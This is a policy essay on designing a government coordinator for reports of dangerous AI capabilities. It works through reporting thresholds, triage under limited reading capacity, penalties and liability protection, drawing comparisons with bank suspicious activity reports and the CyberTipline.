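By this reasoning, a one-in-five chance looks like far too high a threshold for requiring a report. It would be right only if a true warning did just four times as much good as a false alarm does harm. But this reasoning assumes that someone reads every report, which a busy office may not be able to do.

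### An office that can read 100 reports

Suppose developers make 1,000 worrying findings a year, of which 10 are dangerous. If they knew nothing else about each finding, they would give it a 1% chance of being dangerous. That is ten times the break-even line of 0.1%, so they would report all 1,000. An office that could read only 100 of these reports, picked at random, would see, on average, one of the ten dangerous findings.

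A trigger based on test results can do better. A strict one might catch 90% of the 10 dangerous findings and flag 5% of the 990 harmless ones, producing 9 real warnings and about 50 false alarms. A loose one might catch 99% of the dangerous findings and flag 30% of the harmless ones, producing about 10 real warnings and 297 false alarms.

The loose trigger is better if the office can read every report. It catches an average of 0.9 more dangerous findings a year, worth $45 million, and its 248 extra false alarms cost about $12 million. If the office can read only 100 reports, the strict trigger is better. The office can then read every report filed under the strict trigger and see all 9 real warnings. Under the loose trigger, it reads about a third of the reports and sees about 3 real warnings. Missing almost six more warnings costs nearly $300 million on the same assumptions.

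When the office picks reports at random, an extra report helps only if it is more likely to be real than the average report already in the pile. Under the loose trigger, the average report has about a 3% chance of being real, more than thirty times the break-even line.

The office's analysts could take a quick look at each report and review the urgent ones first, rather than picking at random. How well this works depends on how accurately they judge urgency.

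| Trigger | Reports | Real warnings among them | How the office chooses 100 | Real warnings it reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 59 | 9 | Reads them all | 9 |
| Loose | 307 | 10 | At random | 3 |
| Loose | 307 | 10 | Weak triage: the priority pile gets 60% of real warnings and 30% of false alarms | 6 |
| Loose | 307 | 10 | Good triage: the priority pile gets 90% of real warnings and 20% of false alarms | 9 |

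Good triage improves the loose trigger, but here only enough to match the strict one. Analysts would have to sort reports even more accurately for the extra ones to be worthwhile.

The other answer is to hire more readers. Even a random report from the loose pile has about a 3% chance of being a warning worth $50 million, so reading it is worth about $1.6 million, far more than an analyst's time costs. A government that believed these numbers would expand the office. But finding enough people who can judge both a virology protocol and an attack on a cipher might take years, and reports would keep arriving in the meantime.

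### Banks and the "crying wolf" problem

US banks must report a transaction if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that it involves crime. They filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023, or more than 12,000 a day, according to FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects them.

The economist Előd Takáts (2007) explained in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* how a reporting system can produce more reports but less information. In his model, a bank monitors its customers' transactions and privately judges how suspicious each one is. The government can investigate only some of them, so it relies on the bank's reports to choose which. It fines the bank if an unreported transaction later turns out to be money laundering.

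With no fine, the bank has little reason to report anything. A moderate fine leads it to report the transactions that worry it most, which is what the government wants. As the fine rises further, the bank protects itself by reporting transactions it considers less and less suspicious, until it reports nearly everything. The government then knows no more about where to look than if the bank had reported nothing, and the bank has little reason to examine any transaction closely.

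Takáts argued that the United States showed signs of this. Fines had grown and banks were filing many more reports, but prosecutions for money laundering had fallen. This trend is consistent with his model but doesn't prove it, since prosecutors might have had other priorities after 2001.

A survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, found that in 2017 investigators followed up with banks on a median of about 4% of the reports the banks had filed. That figure probably understates the reports' value, because investigators can search the whole database years later without contacting anyone, and the banks had an interest in showing that reporting was too burdensome.

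An archive of reports would be less useful to an AI coordinator than to financial investigators. An old bank report may help convict someone long after the crime, but a warning about a dangerous model loses most of its value once a rival has built a similar one.

### The CyberTipline

O'Brien and colleagues use the CyberTipline as an example of what over-reporting could do to a coordinator. US law requires online platforms to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they know about to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs it and passes the reports to police. The center received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, a drop partly due to letting platforms combine reports about the same viral material.

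Grossman, Pfefferkorn, Thiel and colleagues (2024) interviewed people at platforms, the center and police forces for *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*. They found that the volume of reports overwhelmed police, but the main difficulty was deciding which to investigate first. Two reports could look almost identical even though only one would lead officers to a child in danger. Many platforms left out details that would have helped, or did not indicate when an image was a meme shared in outrage or as a bad joke.

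Even small omissions mattered. If a platform did not say that an employee had viewed a file, the center might be unable to open it, and police might need a warrant.

Most of these reports were not false alarms in the usual sense, since a viral image can be illegal without giving the police new information. AI reports could have the same problem. If one model learns to write better malware and a dozen others match it within months, their developers may file a dozen accurate reports, most of which add little to the first. The coordinator should group reports about the same capability but still count them, because a capability is harder to contain once many models have it.

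Better forms can help a lot. A developer could state in a few boxes whether the ability is new, whether other models have it, and who has access to the developer's model.

### Whether 15 people would still be enough

Kraprayoon and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a US coordinator would receive between 100 and 1,000 capability reports a year. They proposed 15 staff and an initial budget of $8 million a year:

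| Item | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| 15 staff at $400,000 each | $6 million |
| Technology and infrastructure | $1.5 million |
| Communications and outreach | $300,000 |
| Training | $200,000 |

This works out at $80,000 per report at the low end of the range and $8,000 at the high end. If all 15 people handled reports, each would receive one about every eight weeks at the low end, or a little more than one a week at the high end. Most early reports were expected to come from 5 to 10 companies, so each company would file somewhere between 10 and 200 a year.

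These volumes are tiny compared with those of the banks and the CyberTipline. An official can phone ten companies to ask what a report means, but not thousands of banks. AI developers could still have the same incentives to over-report, but they are unlikely to file millions of reports.

The estimate is hard to check against experience because the public does not know how many reports developers have filed under existing laws. But a rough calculation suggests the range is plausible for a fairly strict trigger. If 10 companies each tested six major models or updates a year for four kinds of danger, they would produce 240 results. If half of these led to a report, the coordinator would receive 120 reports a year.

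A looser rule could easily push the number of reports above the range. If 30 developers, including makers of open-weight models, had to report 80% of results, there would be 576 reports. If each finding needed an early warning, a fuller notice and a final report, the coordinator would handle 1,728 documents. Ordinary software flaws would add thousands more if the law did not exempt them.

The budget figure is probably more out of date than the volume figure. It covered triage and compliance work, but separate working groups from government, industry and civil society would verify the threats, and they would need money too. Testing an attack on a water-treatment controller takes equipment, and checking a new weakness in a cipher may occupy several of the few mathematicians who can follow it.

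Kraprayoon and colleagues also designed the office for the conditions of 2024, when they saw no immediate concern that the most advanced models could meaningfully help someone threaten national security. They called it a "fire alarm" for large jumps in ability, and said that Congress and the president could expand it once there was more concrete evidence of major national security implications. After the cryptographic discoveries of December 2026, it is hard to argue that such evidence is missing. By their own plan, the office should now be larger and track gradual improvements as well as sudden ones.

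### Sorting reports by what defenders need to do

Both 2024 proposals recommend copying the Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a method for deciding which software flaws need attention first. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed it with CISA. In CISA's version, an analyst answers questions about a flaw, such as whether anyone is exploiting it, whether attackers could automate the attack, and how much harm it could do to essential services and the public. A decision tree then sorts the flaw into one of four categories based on the answers, from "Track" (fix it on the normal schedule) up to "Act" (fix it as soon as possible).

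A decision tree has an advantage over a numerical score, because anyone who disagrees with the result can find the answer that led to it. The result is also a recommended action, which is more useful to a defender than a rating of 7.4 out of 10.

A version for AI might work like this:

| Finding | Possible harm | Who could use it now | What defenders could do | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model finds a weakness in widely used cryptography | Severe, across many systems | The developer's staff | Replace the cryptography | Act |
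| A model takes over a simulated water-treatment controller once in 50 runs | Severe, but poorly established | The developer's staff | Lend the developer a real controller | Attend, meaning a senior official looks at it soon |
| An open model beats experts on a pathogen test, as several others already have | Possibly severe | Anyone | Little that they are not doing already | Track |

The last row shows a weakness of the method. Each new open model may deserve only a "Track", yet together they may have made an attack much easier. Someone has to review all the tracked models together every few months.

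Triage can also cause the government to miss warnings it has already received. With good triage in the earlier example, about 239 of the 307 reports get the lowest priority, and one of them is real. Reading 10 of these at random each year would give the office only about a 4% chance of finding it. It would make more sense to have a second analyst sort a sample of all reports without seeing the first analyst's answers. If the two often disagreed, the office would learn that the questions were unclear well before a disaster revealed it.

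### Trusted reporters

The coordinator could read reports from reliable sources first. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, for example, national authorities can name expert organizations as "trusted flaggers", and platforms must give priority to their notices of illegal content. An organization can lose the status if it sends too many imprecise or inaccurate notices.

An AI coordinator could offer similar status to evaluators and developers that send complete reports. It should judge them by their care and candor, not by how many of their warnings prove real. If a company reports when it sees a 20% chance of danger, about four in five of its warnings will be false alarms even if its estimates are perfect, and it should not lose its status for that.

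Trusted status could go to the largest companies because they have staff to fill in forms well. An independent researcher's report of something a large developer missed would then wait behind that developer's routine reports. A fair system would consider the reporter's status only when two reports looked about equally urgent. It would also have to monitor trusted companies, since a firm with an excellent record could still understate a finding that threatened its next launch.

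### Separate lines for notice and action

The break-even probability depends on how the government responds to a report. If the government only receives a notice and a false alarm costs $50,000, the break-even probability is 0.1%. If officials delay a release, a mistake might cost the developer $20 million. With the same $50 million benefit, the break-even probability rises to 20 ÷ (20 + 50), or about 29%. A law can therefore set a low threshold for notice and a much higher one for action, for the same reason that it might put a buffer below a threshold that forces a pause.

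Officials with limited time can also handle low-line notices if the notices are short. An official who spent half an hour on each of the 307 early warnings under the loose trigger would finish in about four working weeks. The office could then ask for fuller notices on the 100 that seemed most important. Staged reports make this possible, provided that the early warning fits on a page.

Some information can go in routine reports instead of warnings. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that policymakers should tie cyber reporting to the public purposes it serves. If officials want to track how quickly models are improving at biology, a quarterly table of scores from every developer would help them more than hundreds of urgent notices.

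The separation works only if companies trust it. A developer that sees officials delay a competitor's product because of a 2% estimate will start to word its own estimates more guardedly.

### Penalties for silence and for careless reports

A fine for not reporting sets the probability of danger above which reporting saves a company money. Let p be the chance that the capability is dangerous, f the cost of filing a report, F the fine, and q the chance that the government discovers the failure to report if the capability is dangerous. A company that cares only about money will report when p is greater than f ÷ (q × F).

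If filing a report costs $5,000, the fine for not filing is $1 million and the chance of discovery is 50%, a company saves money by reporting any finding with more than a 1% chance of being reportable. Raising the fine to $100 million lowers that threshold to 0.01%, so the company would report almost anything. This is a simpler form of Takáts's result. Small fines can cause too little reporting if the company expects a report to delay a profitable release. If the delay would cost $20 million, a $1 million fine would never be enough on its own to make the company report.

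Takáts suggested lower fines and a fee for each report. A fee would make a bank think before filing, but it would work badly for AI. To bring the line back up to 1% with the $100 million fine, the total cost of filing would have to rise to $500,000, which a large developer could pay but a university laboratory could not. Companies would also have to pay to file the doubtful early warnings that the law is meant to encourage.

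Penalties for poor reports should therefore depend on whether the developer was careless, not on whether the warning was correct. A developer that left out test results it already had would have to refile the report, and would lose its trusted status if it kept doing so. Fines for poor reports would apply only when a developer deliberately hid an alarming result among dozens of trivial ones. As with a catch-all clause, large fines for failing to report should be reserved for companies that knew a finding qualified.

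Vague definitions would undermine any of these penalties. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that CIRCIA still had no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident four years after it passed, and argues that enforcement depends on defining such terms.

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, makes a related objection in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*. He says disclosure mandates can backfire and produce little useful information, and he favors focusing on critical incidents involving very specific capabilities. That would reduce false alarms, but reports triggered only by incidents would still come after the capability was discovered.

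### Protection from liability

Companies may stay silent because a report could become evidence against them. When the Super Intelligence Force demanded incident reports in October 2026, it relied mostly on threats, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the force also put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for companies to flag breaches and hacks.

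Its approach seemed to be softening by November, although accounts of its November 12 meeting differ. Reuters, citing an administration spokesperson, reported that members discussed options for encouraging critical infrastructure providers to disclose attacks and vulnerabilities "without fear of legal consequences". Such providers, which include banks and power companies, are more likely to be victims of an AI attack than to develop a model.

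*White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software company Emergent, reported that the Force had recommended that federal agencies limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months for AI companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. It dated the meeting two days later than Reuters did. Reuters is the more reliable of the two, and EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) notes that Reuters described a discussion of possible approaches, with no adopted rule or new legal protection. A developer's lawyer could not safely rely on either account. Both also concern attacks and incidents, so the change might not protect a company that had only discovered a dangerous capability.

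The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from liability for certain kinds of monitoring and for sharing cyber threat information with each other or the government. It is due to expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it. Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections extended through 2035, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Even if renewed, the act probably wouldn't cover reports that a model can design a virus, because it applies to cyber threat indicators and defensive measures.

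Kraprayoon and colleagues also note that AI companies may worry about antitrust law if an independent coordinator passes safety information between them. The researchers suggest a safe harbor for safety-related information, which Congress could create by statute or the Federal Trade Commission could offer in a letter promising not to take action.

US pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. If a pilot reports an inadvertent violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will generally not impose a penalty. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and it has limits for repeat offenders. GovAI recommends that governments test safe harbors for candid, early reports of AI incidents, and the aviation rules would be a sensible model because they reward prompt reporting.

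The opposing view is that companies already face too little liability. EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* objects to a Senate proposal to limit major technology firms' liability, and state enforcement against them, while AI is adding to security threats. Jeanmarie, a Future Society representative, told Bloomberg Government that a well-designed reporting system would lower companies' litigation risk anyway, by helping them show they had acted reasonably.

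If filing a report protected a company from liability for the danger it described, the company would have a strong reason to report everything, and the coordinator would get the same flood of reports that Takáts predicted punishment would cause. A narrower protection like CIRCIA's, which covers only the report itself, would leave the company responsible for what it did with the model. But this kind of protection can't control the number of reports by itself. US law already shields banks from lawsuits over their suspicious activity reports, and they still file millions.

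### Whether catastrophic stakes justify over-reporting

Some dangers are so large that any number of false alarms might seem worthwhile. If a true warning about a pandemic virus were worth $50 billion, reporting would break even if only about one report in a million were true. The harm from a missed warning could also be irreversible, whereas a false alarm wastes money and time. Companies usually have commercial reasons to stay silent, so a law that pushed them too hard towards reporting might only cancel out that bias.

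This argument supports a low reporting threshold only when the office can read all the reports it receives. In the earlier example, the office saw 9 real warnings under the strict trigger and about 3 under the loose one. If each warning were worth 1,000 times as much, the office would still see the same number under each trigger, and the loss from missing six more under the loose one would be 1,000 times as large.

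Constant false alarms can also lead officials to dismiss real warnings. The strict trigger produces between five and six false alarms for every real warning, and the loose one produces 30. An official who has dismissed the last 30 reports may dismiss the next one too, even with time to read it properly. When the stakes are very high, it is therefore worth paying for better tests and more people to read reports before loosening the trigger for everything.

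For a few of the worst capabilities, though, the government could set a low reporting threshold and still read every report. If 50 of the year's 1,000 findings concerned pandemic viruses, developers could report all 50, and the office could read them with half its capacity left. The list of these capabilities would have to stay short, because each addition would leave fewer staff to read the other reports.
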